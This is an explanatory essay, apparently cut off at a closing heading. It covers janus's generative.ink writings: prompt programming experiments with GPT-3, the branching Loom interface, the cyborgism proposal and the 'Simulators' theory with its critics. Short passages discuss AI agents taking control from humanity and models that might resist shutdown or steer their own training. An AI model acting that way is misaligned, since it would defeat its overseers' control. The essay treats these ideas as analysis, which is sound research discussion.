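# generative.ink: janus's website, simulator theory and the Loom interface

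## The website and its early experiments in prompting GPT-3

generative.ink is the website of janus, a pseudonymous writer on large language models, the programs that produce text by predicting it. The site holds essays on how such models behave, practical advice on writing input for them, small experiments, and fiction that janus made with them. Most of it concerns GPT-3, the model that the company OpenAI announced in May 2020. A reader new to the site could start from *link to language models are multiverse generators*, a short recommendation on the forum LessWrong, which picks out the essays "Language models are multiverse generators" and "Methods of prompt programming" along with more literary pieces such as "Prophecies". The essayist Gwern Branwen, whose early work with GPT-3 janus drew on heavily, keeps copies of some of the pages on his own site.

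janus also goes by the name repligate. A half-joking wiki entry, *Janus*, dates their first appearance to 2020, on the Discord server of the AI research group EleutherAI. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, introduced them as someone who worked at Conjecture, a startup in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), and whose hobby of getting GPT-3 to do interesting things looked suspiciously like the job.

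### How a base model continues a text

The original GPT-3 was a base model, meaning that OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. The training text was hundreds of gigabytes of books, articles, blogs and internet comments. Nobody had to label it, because the right answer at each position was the token that came next in the source.

After training, the model takes a stretch of text, the prompt, and returns a probability for every token that could follow. A separate program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this gives a rollout. The probability of a whole continuation is a product of single steps:

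P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each token's probability depends on every token drawn before it, so one unlikely word near the start can change the rest of the text. A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws less likely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely one, and janus noticed that once repeating the last phrase becomes the most likely continuation, the text repeats it forever.

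A base model's prompt is the beginning of a document, and its output is a guess at the rest. The model has no separate channel for commands. If someone types a question, an answer is one plausible continuation, but so is a second question, as on an exam paper. Prompting a base model therefore means writing a beginning whose natural continuation is the text one wants.

### From AI Dungeon to the essays

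janus found GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that was then the only public way to reach the model. By their own later account they soon dropped the game's format, in which the player types an action and the model narrates what happens, and let the model write at length while they made small edits and asked for retries. For the first month or two their historical scenes kept sliding into surrealism and horror. OpenAI then gave janus access to its API, the interface through which other programs send prompts and receive text, and janus built Loom, an editor for branching text.

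This intensive work lasted about six months. "Language models are multiverse generators", which compares a model's many possible continuations to the branching worlds of quantum mechanics, came out in early 2021. "Methods of prompt programming" dates from the same year, and janus was still correcting it in November. "Simulators", the essay that made the site's ideas widely known, followed in September 2022 and recast the base model as a kind of simulation engine.

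The prompting work was also written up in a formal paper, which is the easiest part of this early material to check. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, February 2021) presents a small experiment and a general theory of prompts. "Methods of prompt programming" began as an adaptation of the paper's second half.

### Do examples teach, or only point?

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, begins with the observation that people can often do a new task passably after a brief instruction or a couple of demonstrations. OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-3 similarly, using zero-shot prompts that contained only a description of the task and few-shot prompts that added some solved examples. Scores rose with the number of examples, and zero-shot scores were often less than half of those with many examples. The paper's title encouraged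 the common interpretation that GPT-3 learns the task from the examples while it runs.

Reynolds and McDonell dispute that reading. Ten pairs of sentences contain almost no French, so if GPT-3 translates well after seeing them, the vocabulary and grammar of both languages must already be in its weights, the numbers that training fixed. On this view, the examples help the model *locate* a task it can already perform. If so, a prompt that identifies the task just as clearly without examples should work about as well, which can be tested.

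Reynolds and McDonell tested this on French-to-English translation, using a standard public dataset and the BLEU score, which measures how much a machine translation's wording overlaps with a human reference translation (higher is better). They used Babbage and Curie, two of the smaller GPT-3 models on OpenAI's API. They imitated OpenAI's original prompt and also wrote two of their own. The "simple colon" prompt puts the label "French:" before the source phrase and the label "English:" on the next line, with nothing after it. The "master translator" prompt gives a French phrase, followed by a statement that a masterful translator flawlessly renders it in English.

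| Prompt | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published score, no examples | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| OpenAI's published score, 1 example | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| OpenAI's published score, 64 examples | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's prompt, rerun, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's prompt, rerun, 1 example | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's prompt, rerun, 10 examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
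| Simple colon, 1 example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon, 10 examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator, no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the colon prompt with no examples scored 33.3, more than five points above OpenAI's prompt with ten, and adding ten examples to the colon prompt changed the score by a tenth of a point. The case is weaker on Babbage, where the colon prompt with no examples scored below OpenAI's prompt with ten, and only the master translator prompt scored above it. No zero-shot prompt on either model reached the score that OpenAI had published for 64 examples, a condition Reynolds and McDonell could not repeat because of API limits.

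The baseline is also unreliable. With one example, OpenAI's prompt scored 24.1 on Curie in the rerun, compared with the 31.4 OpenAI had reported. Reynolds and McDonell suggest that the API had changed or that they did not know all the settings. They also had to infer the sizes of the two models (6.7 and 13 billion parameters) because OpenAI had not stated them. If Curie was smaller than they assumed, that could explain the low scores. This problem affects comparisons with OpenAI's published results, but not those among the rerun and custom prompts, which use the same models.

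Perhaps more telling, adding one example to the colon prompt lowered its score by more than five points on both models. When Reynolds and McDonell looked at the output, they found that content from the example had leaked into the answer, as though the two French phrases belonged to one story. This "semantic contamination", as they call it, is hard to reconcile with the idea that each example teaches the model how to do the task.

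They also noticed that when OpenAI's zero-shot prompt failed, it often failed completely, with GPT-3 writing another French sentence or a row of underscores for a pupil to fill in. As a rough calculation, suppose that every genuine attempt on Curie scored 33.3, as the colon prompt did, and every non-attempt scored zero. Non-attempts on about 44% of the sentences would then lower the score to the observed 18.7, with no difference in translating ability. Reynolds and McDonell predicted that removing these failures would make the scores with 0 and 64 examples converge, but they did not run that analysis, which would have tested their hypothesis most directly.

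The experiment supports the claim that a well-made prompt can replace ten examples on at least one task and at least one model. It cannot support the general claim that models never learn tasks from examples. Translation was the most favourable case for that claim, since nobody supposes that a model could learn French from ten sentences. A harder test would be a task whose rule the model could not have met before, and some evidence of that kind suggests that models can learn from examples. *who models the models that model models*, an exploration of GPT-3 on numerical data, reports that the model predicted the class of items from the Iris dataset (measurements of flowers, labelled by species) from rows of numbers alone. A commenter who had expected it to fail badly found the result surprising. The training text probably contained some of the Iris data, which is widely used in statistics courses,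 but bare digits do not identify the task in the way that "French:" and "English:" do.

I suspect the two accounts are closer than they look, and an example in "Methods of prompt programming" shows this. janus invents a language, Roish, in which every English word gains the ending "ro", and specifies it with a single translated sentence. One can say that the model locates the familiar operation of adding a suffix. But the suffix itself appears only in the example, and picking the right rule out of all possible rules from one example is a good part of what people ordinarily mean by learning.

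Later work on translation fits this mixed picture. Garcia, Bansal and colleagues (2023) trained a model only on unpaired text and included five high-quality translations in its prompt. It matched specialised translation systems and beat the best English-to-Chinese entry in a 2021 news translation competition. The model had already learned Chinese in training, but the examples were still useful.

### Programming in natural language

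If prompts mostly locate abilities, the prompt writer has to indicate the right one. The site's advice starts with direct specification, which means naming or evoking a task the model can already do. The name may be a single word, such as "translate", or a compound, such as a request to rephrase a paragraph for a second-grader. The parts of a compound combine somewhat like functions in a program. In an example from Branwen's *GPT 3*, Sharif Shameem found that GPT-3 could often write working web-page code from a description of, for instance, five buttons, each with a random colour and number.

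When an intention is awkward to spell out, janus recommends specification by proxy, in which a familiar character or situation stands in for a long list of requirements. For example, if a user asks directly for explanations that are thorough, simple and point out the user's mistakes, GPT-3 may produce a comic dialogue in which the user is always wrong and the other speaker grows increasingly exasperated. A scene between a teacher and a student implies the same qualities and tends to keep them consistent.

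The third method is demonstration, or few-shot prompting. Some readers had concluded from the paper that zero-shot prompts are always better, but janus replied, "Certainly not!" Examples are the best choice when a task needs an unusual format, or when showing is easier than describing. They also cause characteristic bugs. When janus used real search pages as examples to prompt GPT-3 for imitation Google results, the model put a Wikipedia page first even for searches where one was unlikely. A prompt without examples came closer to the variety of real results.

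All three methods rely on the fact that a base model's output represents the ways in which anyone might continue the prompt, not just one particular person. A good prompt must therefore fit the wanted continuation and also rule out unwanted ones. Reynolds and McDonell and the site's essay both illustrate this with a translation prompt. The first version reads "Translate French to English:", followed by a French sentence that begins "Mon corps est un transformateur de soi". The most common failure is a second French sentence, which is a reasonable continuation because the passage to be translated might well have been longer. A line break after the sentence makes English more likely, but passages can run over several lines. Changing the instruction to "Translate this French sentence to English" makes clear that there is only one sentence. Quotation marks show where it ends, but a French passage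 may itself contain quoted dialogue. The last change is to label the source "French:" and end the prompt with the label "English:", after which almost anything other than a translation would be a strange continuation.

### Room to reason, and a list to sort

The other main piece of advice is to have the model work through multi-step problems before it gives an answer, since reasoning that comes after an answer tends only to justify it. If the first token has to contain the answer, the model has a single pass of computation in which to reach it. A model can instead use its own output as scratch paper, because every intermediate result it writes becomes part of the prompt for the next token. Opening with a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" encourages this. To recover the answer automatically, a program can check after every token how probable the phrase "Thus,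 the correct answer is" has become, and insert it when that probability peaks.

The demonstrations were less persuasive than the argument. Asked for f(f(3)) where f(x) = x·x, GPT-3 split the problem into steps and correctly found that f(3) is 9, but gave a final answer of 27 instead of 81. The paper uses this output to illustrate the method. janus later admitted that they had thought similar reasoning on the site was correct until a reader pointed out the error months afterwards. The site marks seven attempts at questions with a definite answer, made with four different phrasings, and only two succeeded. In one of the failures, the prompt had GPT-3 summon a suitable expert, and it chose John von Neumann but described him staring in silence instead of giving an answer.

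The idea was still right. More than a year later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) reported large gains on a range of arithmetic, symbolic and logical tests from putting "Let's think step by step" before each answer, with no examples, which is far better evidence than a handful of transcripts.

The list-sorting experiment has held up less well in later tests. janus asked GPT-3 to sort lists of numbers and reported that accuracy fell steadily as they added examples after a description of the task. A zero-shot prompt that looked like a tutorial on Python's sorting function did better. This suggested that examples distracted the model and that framing the task as a suitable document helped. A later rerun on davinci-002, another OpenAI base model, supported only the first idea. On lists of ten numbers, accuracy was about 25% with 32 examples and about 60% with none, whether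 the zero-shot prompt was plain or looked like a Python tutorial. On Mixtral 8x7B, a base model from Mistral, the differences between kinds of prompt were within the margin of error.

How well the advice applies to current models depends on post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant. An assistant trained to follow instructions will seldom answer a translation request with more French, so the elaborate repairs matter mainly to people who still work with base models. Models are now largely trained to reason step by step, so users rarely have to ask for it. Including examples in the prompt is still a standard technique. A 2025 University of Edinburgh lecture teaches it as a way to use skills the model developed in training without changing its weights, which is close to what Reynolds and McDonell proposed. web.dev's *Prompt engineering*, a lesson for web developers, presents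 a prompt as a set of components to version and test, and matches each technique to the situations that suit it. Neither lesson measures how much examples help a 2026 model. The safest part of janus's advice is probably its narrowest recommendation, which is to use examples when the format is unusual and check whether they do any harm.

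## The Loom: writing with a model by branching and choosing

A base model run twice on the same prompt will usually produce two different texts. Most programs generate only one. janus's essay "Language models are multiverse generators" starts from the idea of keeping both texts, continuing each in several ways and exploring the resulting tree. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) presented the same idea at a workshop on user interfaces in *Multiversal views on language models*. They call the tree a multiverse and compare it to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957.

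Quantum theory predicts only the probabilities of a measurement's outcomes. In the textbook account, measurement makes one outcome real, while in Everett's, all of them happen, each in its own branch of the world, and the observer in each branch sees a single result. For a language model, drawing a token corresponds to measurement. From the end of any one rollout, the past text looks fixed and the future looks open, but a different draw at any earlier point would have led to a different history.

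The two kinds of branching are otherwise different. A quantum branch has an amplitude, a number that can be negative or complex, so two routes to the same outcome can cancel each other out, whereas token probabilities can only add up. Everett's branches all exist whether or not anyone looks at them, but a branch of text exists only after someone has sampled it. Everett's branches in practice do not rejoin after they separate, while Reynolds and McDonell want writers to be able to merge theirs.

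One could also object that almost anything with many options at each step would fit the description. A chess engine, for example, scores the available moves. Converting those scores into probabilities, drawing a move and repeating the process would generate a multiverse of games. (The structure is not strictly a tree, since different orders of moves can reach the same position, but this matters little here.) On this view, the multiverse sounds profound only because people read meaning into text so readily. The objection seems right as a criticism of the physics analogy, since everything the analogy explains already follows from multiplying token probabilities. It is weaker against the practical idea, because chess players do explore an engine's lines as a tree and find it useful.

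### From the retry button to the tree

The *preface to simulacra and simulators*, which introduces a collection of janus's essays, credits the multiverse idea with helping to inspire the Loom. janus gives a more practical account in an appendix to *Cyborgism*, an essay on alignment research by Nicholas Kees and janus (2023). In AI Dungeon, GPT-3's first output was typically far worse than what enough retries of the same prompt would yield, and each retry took about 15 seconds. Often several outputs were worth continuing, but the game could not store them. janus saved the alternatives in linked Google documents, then in a diagram, and later built a web app that ran many AI Dungeon games in parallel and showed up to a dozen continuations at once. The Loom followed when janus got direct access to GPT-3.

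Loom's basic unit is the node, which its *glossary / ontology* defines as a container for a segment of text. The writer's opening is the root node. When the writer asks for continuations, the program sends the text to the model and stores each result as a child of the current node. The writer reads the children, selects one, perhaps changes a few words, and generates again from there. An edit can overwrite the passage or become a new sibling, which preserves the original. If the story later goes wrong, the writer can return to an earlier node and ask for more children. The writer can also branch from the middle of a node, and the program then splits the node in two at that point.

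The current text is the path from the root to the selected node, with all its segments joined together. Only the last 6,000 characters of the path go into the prompt. In a long piece, the prompt therefore no longer includes the opening, and the writer has to keep new text consistent with it. The writer can also attach a hidden note, or "memory", to a node.

The program's public code, socketteer's *loom*, has two main views. The reading view shows a single path as continuous prose. The tree view shows the nodes as a diagram, where the writer can collapse branches, move them or attach them elsewhere. The merge commands join a node to its parent or its children, which is a more limited kind of merging than the 2021 paper described. Each node has only one parent, so a writer who wants two storylines to lead into the same final chapter has to copy it.

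The "block multiverse" view shows probabilities instead of finished passages. It draws the possible next tokens as blocks sized by their probability, then the tokens that could follow each of those, and so on. If "the" has a probability of 0.4 as the next token, and "king" has a probability of 0.25 after "the", the block for "the king" takes up 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 of the picture. Clicking on "the" enlarges its block to fill the view, and "king" then takes up a quarter. The writer can also enter a real continuation, which the program colours black, to see the probability the model assigned to it at each step.

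A picture like this helps show where branching is worthwhile. If one token has a probability of 99%, four samples will nearly always agree, so a fork there offers little choice. Reynolds and McDonell therefore suggest adaptive branching, which adds forks only where the model's predictions are spread out.

### What twenty bits of choice can do

Suppose a writer generates four continuations, keeps one, and continues from it, making ten choices in all. Each choice of one from four is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so ten choices apply at most 20 bits of selection. The full tree would have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 complete paths and about 1.4 million passages. The writer reads 40 of those passages and four complete paths.

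The figure is an upper limit, because someone who picks at random applies no selection at all. It also limits how far choosing can change the odds. A passage can be chosen only if it turns up among the four samples, and the chance of that is at most four times its chance of turning up in a single draw. Over ten steps this gives

P(text | model and curator) ≤ 4¹⁰ × P(text | model)

so curation of this kind can make a particular text at most about a million times as likely as it was for the model alone. That is small next to the odds against any particular long text. If the ten passages have 100 tokens each, and the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens (three bits per token), a typical text of that length has a probability of around 1 in 2³⁰⁰⁰. The curator accounts for 20 bits out of 3,000, or less than 1%.

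The model supplies nearly all the bits in that count, which weights them equally even though some matter more than others. Most of the model's 3,000 bits decide details such as which of two near-synonyms to use, while the curator can use all 20 to decide what the text is about. With 20 bits, as with 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions, the curator can pick one option from about a million.

janus's own practice goes well beyond the example. They report generating fewer than five continuations on average but sometimes as many as 100 (a choice worth up to 6.6 bits), and usually branching again within a paragraph. Their largest tree runs to about 10,000 pages, with a longest path of about 300. They could control any feature of the text they liked, they found, but only so many at once, which is what one would expect if each choice supplies only a few bits.

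### Who wrote "Prophecies"?

"Prophecies" shows how much a curator can do before the model writes anything. It is a list of dated quotations about language, books and thinking machines, with a warning at the top that some are apocryphal. The earlier entries include Milton on the life in books and the mathematician I. J. Good on the first ultraintelligent machine. The list then continues into years that were still in the future when janus made it. This is an excellent prompt for a base model because, after dozens of dated quotations on one theme, the model is likely to follow a new year with another quotation by a suitable author, written as though the intervening events had happened.

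Many of the later entries are attributed to real people who never wrote them. An entry for 2025, for example, describes an automated board meeting and is attributed to "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a real essay that Bill Joy published in 2000. The real quotations and the generated ones are not clearly separated. An entry for 2020 is attributed to the novelist Anthony Burgess, who died in 1993.

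*Claude's dark spiritual AI futurism*, a LessWrong post, describes giving the "Prophecies" entries up to 2022 to Claude Opus, an Anthropic chat model, and asking for more quotations from 2023 onwards. The results were dark and spiritual, as the title suggests. If the tone persists with a different model and without janus choosing the continuations, much of it probably comes from the opening quotations, which janus also selected but other people wrote. The comparison is loose, because Claude Opus had gone through post-training and its training text may have included "Prophecies". A better test would use the original base model and opening, and have readers compare uncurated continuations with janus's without knowing which were which.

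janus's *language ex machina* leaves the model much more to do. The prompt was just a heading, "Natural Language as Executable Code", and a mark that opens a quotation. From there code-davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, produced a long essay on language models as machines that carry a text forward in time, with janus choosing the branches and making occasional small edits. Most of its links lead nowhere, and it includes an invented quotation from Richard Feynman. janus nevertheless told a commenter that the content was "very much due to me", although they had written almost none of the words. Most of the ideas, they said, were theirs, or too close to theirs for coincidence.

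One reader was unimpressed and wrote, "Curated babble is still babble." Three years later, the same critic added that selection can work only if there is something in the babble to find. Others found the essay profound, and janus took the number of intelligent admirers as evidence that it could not be nonsense. The critic replied that intelligent people have believed crazy things throughout history. I think the critic has the stronger argument on this point, but janus also offers more specific evidence.

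The model contributed at least one connection to the essay that janus, its curator, had not explicitly considered. They already thought that much of the detail in a text sampled from GPT comes from the arbitrary outcomes of random draws. The essay drew a parallel with physics, where the chance outcomes of measurements supply much of the detail in any one quantum branch. Janus later found the same idea about physics in Seth Lloyd's book *Programming the Universe*.

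Readers also tend to see such texts after more than one round of selection. Astral Codex Ten quotes a Loom story in the style of a Harry Potter fan novel. In it, a professor describes magical books that hold many possible plots, and the characters come close to describing GPT-3. Scott Alexander calls it a "rigged demo" because janus picked a favourite after a long time at the Loom, and Alexander then quoted the best parts. Stories of this kind also have less mysterious causes, such as GPT-3's mistakes. When it gives a Victorian character a mobile phone, a dream or a simulation becomes a sensible explanation for what follows.

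### Cyborgism

*Cyborgism* proposes using this way of working to speed up alignment research. A "cyborg" here is a person who works so closely with a model that the two think as one system, directed only by the person's preferences. Connor Leahy of Conjecture coined the name. The proposal responded to OpenAI's plan to have automated assistants do much of alignment research under human supervision.

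Kees and janus thought base models were badly suited to that job. Such models do not pursue goals, they lose coherence over long documents, they have no information about the current situation beyond the prompt, and the quality of their output varies wildly. Fixing all of these problems would produce most of an autonomous agent, the kind of system Kees and janus expected to take control from humanity by default. They also feared that automated assistants would become really useful only shortly before agents became dangerous, which would leave little time to benefit from the assistants. They thought restricting a system to following orders or answering questions would not help much, because it would need nearly all the same fixes.

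Their alternative is to leave the model as it is and have a person supply the goals, the memory and the contact with reality. This makes several of the model's faults useful. Because small changes in wording easily divert the model, it will follow any line of thought, and because it has no memory of yesterday's failed approach, it can start afresh. Uneven quality is a problem for a public chatbot, whose worst answers matter most, but it helps a researcher who can sample twenty answers and keep the best. Post-training reduces the variety that this selection depends on, so janus works almost exclusively with base models.

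Kees and janus acknowledge that the plan might not work, and they describe much of the evidence for it as anecdotal. It might also lead to the agents it was meant to avoid, because nearly every way of making a tool more useful gives it more independence. They compare this to a missile, which becomes far more accurate once it can steer itself. Records of people steering models would also be tempting training data for automating the steering. They worry most that researchers who make AI more powerful could use the same tools. Keeping the tools obscure might prevent this, but it would be harder to do the better the tools worked.

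janus wrote that GPT-3 had not been "massively directly helpful" for alignment research because it was still too weak. They had used it to explore concepts, draft posts from outlines and simulate critics, and it had become a running joke that GPT had already suggested whatever idea a collaborator came up with. They claimed a larger, indirect benefit, which was that months of close work with GPT-3 taught them how such models behave. The ideas in "Simulators" came out of that experience.

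Some commenters doubted that the gains could ever be large. They appealed to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process can speed up when only part of it does. If a model takes over a share p of the work and does it instantly, the whole becomes faster by a factor of at most

S = 1 / (1 − p)

Delegating half the work to a model can at most double the speed, and delegating 90% can at most make it ten times as fast. One commenter expected the real gain to be under 50%. These limits assume that the work stays the same, but Kees and janus hoped for kinds of thinking that people cannot do at all without a model. The limits don't apply to such thinking, but that hope is also much harder to test.

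A deeper objection is that nobody knows how to tell whether the person in such a system is still in control. Every passage the model writes also takes the text somewhere, and the person chooses only among the directions on offer, although Kees and janus describe the human as the only one steering. Before the Loom existed, janus was guiding a story in AI Dungeon when one branch produced an operating manual for a "Loom of Time", which described the interface they had been trying to imagine. They were sure that their selections had led there, but they had not chosen to get a manual. This may be harmless if the part the model decides is aimless, but if the model has consistent leanings of its own, they will accumulate over thousands of tokens, and a few bits of choice per paragraph may not be enough to correct them.

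Writing this way also carried personal risks. A reader who had tried something similar said they had lost the boundary between their own thoughts and the generated text, been hurt by what characters said, and slept too little. janus had felt the same loss of boundary and designed interfaces to encourage it. janus also found that seeing several continuations side by side reduced the emotional effect of each one, and recommended working this way only to psychologically resilient people.

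The strategic case has held up less well than the method. It depended on base models being useful while agents were still poor, but developers have since built agents that complete long software tasks with little help. Leaving base models as they are no longer does much to delay agents. A person using a Loom may still find ideas that an assistant would not offer, but that claim is about creativity and needs separate evidence.

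### Later Looms, and the missing measurements

Interest in the approach outlasted the first program. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (ukc10014, 2023) reports that participants in AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, two programmes for new alignment researchers, were working on cyborgism that year. Conjecture hosted its own version of the Loom, Bonsai. By then janus considered the open-source program old and difficult to use, and said the newer versions were not public.

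Later versions mostly make the same process easier to run. The original code can now use models on the writer's own computer, such as the base version of Meta's Llama 3 8B. This matters because the method needs base models, which companies may stop offering. Another version runs in a web browser and lets the user choose how many continuations each model generates. GitLoom stores branches of text with Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code.

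Pantheon, which LessWrong's *Cyborgism* page lists as the work of Kees and Sofia Vanhanen, reverses the usual roles at the Loom. The user types out a train of thought, and simulated characters respond with comments and questions. MIT CSAIL's *Conceptual Multiverse Demo* branches the model's reasoning instead of its wording. The AI works through a series of questions, each with several possible answers, and different answers lead to different outputs. This may suit research better than a tree of passages, because a user can see which decision separates two results without reading both in full.

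The literature on the Loom does not measure whether using it makes people better writers or researchers. Reynolds and McDonell offer early insights from developing and testing their own interface. *Cyborgism* relies on the testimony of janus, who invented the tool and is probably its most practised user. The MIT group ran human evaluations, whose participants chose the prompts in its demo, but its interface differs too much from the Loom for the results to show much about it. In a direct test, two groups of writers would have the same base model and the same amount of time, one with a Loom and the other with only a retry button, and readers would judge the texts without knowing which group had written them. The test would also have to count the hours, since a writer who reads four continuations to keep one discards three-quarters of what they read.

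## GPT as a simulator: the 2022 argument and its critics

janus published "Simulators" in September 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The essay considers what a base model would become if next-token prediction kept improving towards its limit. Alignment researchers had mostly imagined powerful AI as a machine that pursues a goal. After two years with GPT-3, janus thought this picture led people to expect the wrong things from it. (They write "GPT" for any transformer, the usual design for language models, that learns by predicting the next token.)

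### Agent, oracle, genie, tool, clone

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had given the field a set of categories for advanced AI. The one that worried people most was the agent, which takes whatever actions serve its objective. In a game-playing program such as AlphaGo, the trained network is the player. GPT's goals instead belong to the characters in the text it writes. Depending on the prompt, it can plan a smuggling run in detail or plan the smuggler's arrest. Its training favours neither planner. Both can appear in the same scene, and either may disappear when the scene ends.

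GPT's training text contains mistakes, jokes and lies, and a model that matches the text well has to reproduce them where they are likely, unlike an oracle, which gives true answers to questions. janus cites a user who got a correct answer by telling the model to simulate a "supersmart" version of itself. If changing the character can improve an answer, a benchmark score measures the model with one particular prompt, and a better prompt may exist.

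A genie carries out commands, and a tool does one specific job. GPT can act as either because people often write down instructions and their results, but its training text contains many other patterns too.

Behaviour cloning, in which a program learns a skill by copying recorded actions, comes closest to describing GPT. janus accepts that GPT is a case of it but objects to what the term suggests. It traditionally means copying one demonstrator, whereas most useful prompts describe situations that nobody in the training text was ever in. The demonstrators' skill also doesn't strictly limit what the program can learn. A system called the Decision Transformer learned from random trajectories and could still match the best methods of its kind.

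### A law and the things that obey it

janus's alternative is the simulator, a model trained to predict data and then used as a rule that carries any text forward. Whatever appears in the text, be it a detective, a web page or a thunderstorm, is a simulacrum (plural simulacra).

Training pushes such a model towards what janus calls the simulation objective, which is that for any opening text, the model's probabilities for the next token should match those of the process that produced the training text. Training uses log loss, which is −log₂ q bits when the model gave the real next token a probability of q. The average loss is lowest when the model predicts the true probabilities. Suppose that after some phrase the next word is "king" 70% of the time and "queen" 30%. A model that predicts those probabilities has an average loss of 0.88 bits, while one that puts 99% on "king" and 1% on "queen"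 averages 2.00.

A perfect model of this kind would relate to its text roughly as the laws of physics relate to the world. The same laws govern a student who fails an exam and one who passes, so we attribute the result to the student rather than to physics. janus argues that a wrong answer from GPT is likewise evidence about the simulacrum that the prompt set up, and much weaker evidence about the network. They also compare GPT to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Some patterns, called gliders, move across the grid, but this movement is a property of the patterns and not of the rule.

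The analogy has a weakness, which janus acknowledged but left for a later post. A student's knowledge is in the student's brain, which is part of the physical state, whereas much of what a GPT character knows is in the network, which corresponds to physical law in the analogy.

Separating the law from the simulacra leads to the prediction orthogonality thesis, which states that a model trained for prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of competence, up to a limit set by the model's own capability. The name recalls Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. Bereska and Gavves (2023), in *Taming Simulators*, illustrate prediction orthogonality with the hero of a story. Adding enemies helps prediction because it fits the usual plot, but it harms the hero. Lower loss also need not make characters more intelligent, since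 predicting a foolish character accurately means predicting foolish behavior.

### What training never scores

Gwern Branwen remarked that people who use GPT for long enough come to see it as an agent that cares only about playing roles. janus objects that such an agent should steer texts towards easy passages, try to improve itself and resist being switched off, all in order to predict better.

Training does not push the model toward writing easily predicted text. The loss is computed only on existing text, and each prediction starts from the real tokens before it, whatever the model had predicted for them. Because the model never generates text and continues from it during training, such a habit would never lower the loss.

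janus contrasts this with a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network makes images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. One GAN trained on anime portraits always hides its characters' hands. Hands are difficult to draw, and the first network gets its score on images that it produced itself, so avoiding them pays. GPT gets no such chance to avoid the difficult tokens.

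The argument shows that training does not reward such behaviour, but not that it cannot arise. A network might acquire preferences about the effects of its output as a by-product of becoming good at prediction. janus assumes that this has not happened and lists it as an open problem. The argument also does not show that the simulacra are safe, since a simulated criminal connected to a real bank account could steal real money whatever the training objective was.

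### One text, several possible authors

A prompt rarely settles who is writing. The usual way to express this is a gloss on the essay and not janus's own derivation:

P(next | text) = Σₛ P(s | text) × P(next | s, text)

Here s ranges over the possible sources of the text. The model's prediction is an average of what each source would write next, weighted by how probable that source is given the text so far.

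Suppose only a reporter or a satirist could have written a prompt, with prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The reporter would open a piece this way with probability 0.2 and the satirist with probability 0.8. Multiplying each author's prior by this probability gives 0.18 and 0.08. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.26, gives posterior probabilities of about 0.69 for the reporter and 0.31 for the satirist.

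If the reporter would use a particular next word 5% of the time and the satirist 50%, the model should give it a probability of 0.69 × 0.05 + 0.31 × 0.5, or about 0.19. If the program draws that word, the satirist's share rises from 31% to 82%, and the rest of the rollout will probably be satire. An ambiguous prompt can therefore produce a definite character that nobody asked for. This also helps explain how a single choice at the Loom can settle so much of the text that follows.

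janus admits that text leaves out a great deal about its source. Two people in different circumstances may write the same opening and then diverge, and the opening cannot tell a model which of them wrote it. The training text is also a biased sample, so many different "laws" could fit it equally well and disagree about unfamiliar prompts. A 2026 paper, summarised in PulseAugur's *Paper questions usefulness of next-token prediction in LLMs*, presses the point about missing circumstances. It argues that next-token prediction captures how people produce language only if the text so far contains everything relevant about their intentions and situation, which it often does not. This limits what a base model can learn about writers, but the formula survives, because an average over the unknown circumstances is still the best prediction that the text allows.

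### Does "simulator" add anything to "predictor"?

In "Simulator framing and confusions about LLMs", Beth Barnes doubted that calling a model a simulator adds much to asking which token would come next in the training data. Barnes had met people who thought a good enough model could emulate a particular computer's terminal and reveal what was stored on that machine. But unless the training text included that exact exchange, the model has no fixed fact to recover. The natural continuation is whatever someone would have written at that point, which may be invented. The same applies to the results of an expensive experiment that nobody has run.

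*You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* tests the simulator frame by asking a model for reviews of non-existent films by characters known for their honesty. An honest character would admit to not knowing the film, but the model wrote the reviews. This is easy to explain as prediction, because in the training text a heading that promises a review usually has one beneath it. A defender could fairly reply that the model was simulating a page of reviews and not the honest person. But this reply chooses the simulacrum after seeing the result, and a frame that allows that can accommodate almost any result.

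The better defence of the simulator idea is that it is useful in practice. One LessWrong reviewer already knew every fact in "Simulators" but had needed a separate argument against each mistaken claim about GPT. After reading it, the reviewer could answer those claims with a single word. Another sceptic asked why AlphaZero, a chess program that looks ahead position by position, was not also a simulator. The reply was that AlphaZero cannot take the first twenty moves of a Magnus Carlsen game and continue like Carlsen. Its training rewards strong moves and removes the variety that GPT's training preserves.

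The simulator frame also gives a rule of thumb that a base model will continue whatever real process most likely produced the prompt. People seldom write scientifically careful raps about the benefits of donating blood, and base models struggle to write them too, unless the prompt implies a writer who is good at both science and rap. The rule has exceptions, such as factoring a very large number, which GPT can't do whatever character it simulates.

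One could derive the same rule from next-token prediction alone. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) also try to understand language models through the problem they were trained to solve, in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. janus has since written that the ideas in "Simulators" are mostly obvious and uncontroversial, and that the essay was useful because it gave people words for them. Scott Alexander points out in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that "predictor" has its own defect. At the level where a model is a next-token predictor, a person is a next-sensation predictor, and few people think this settles what a person is.

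### Yudkowsky and the actress

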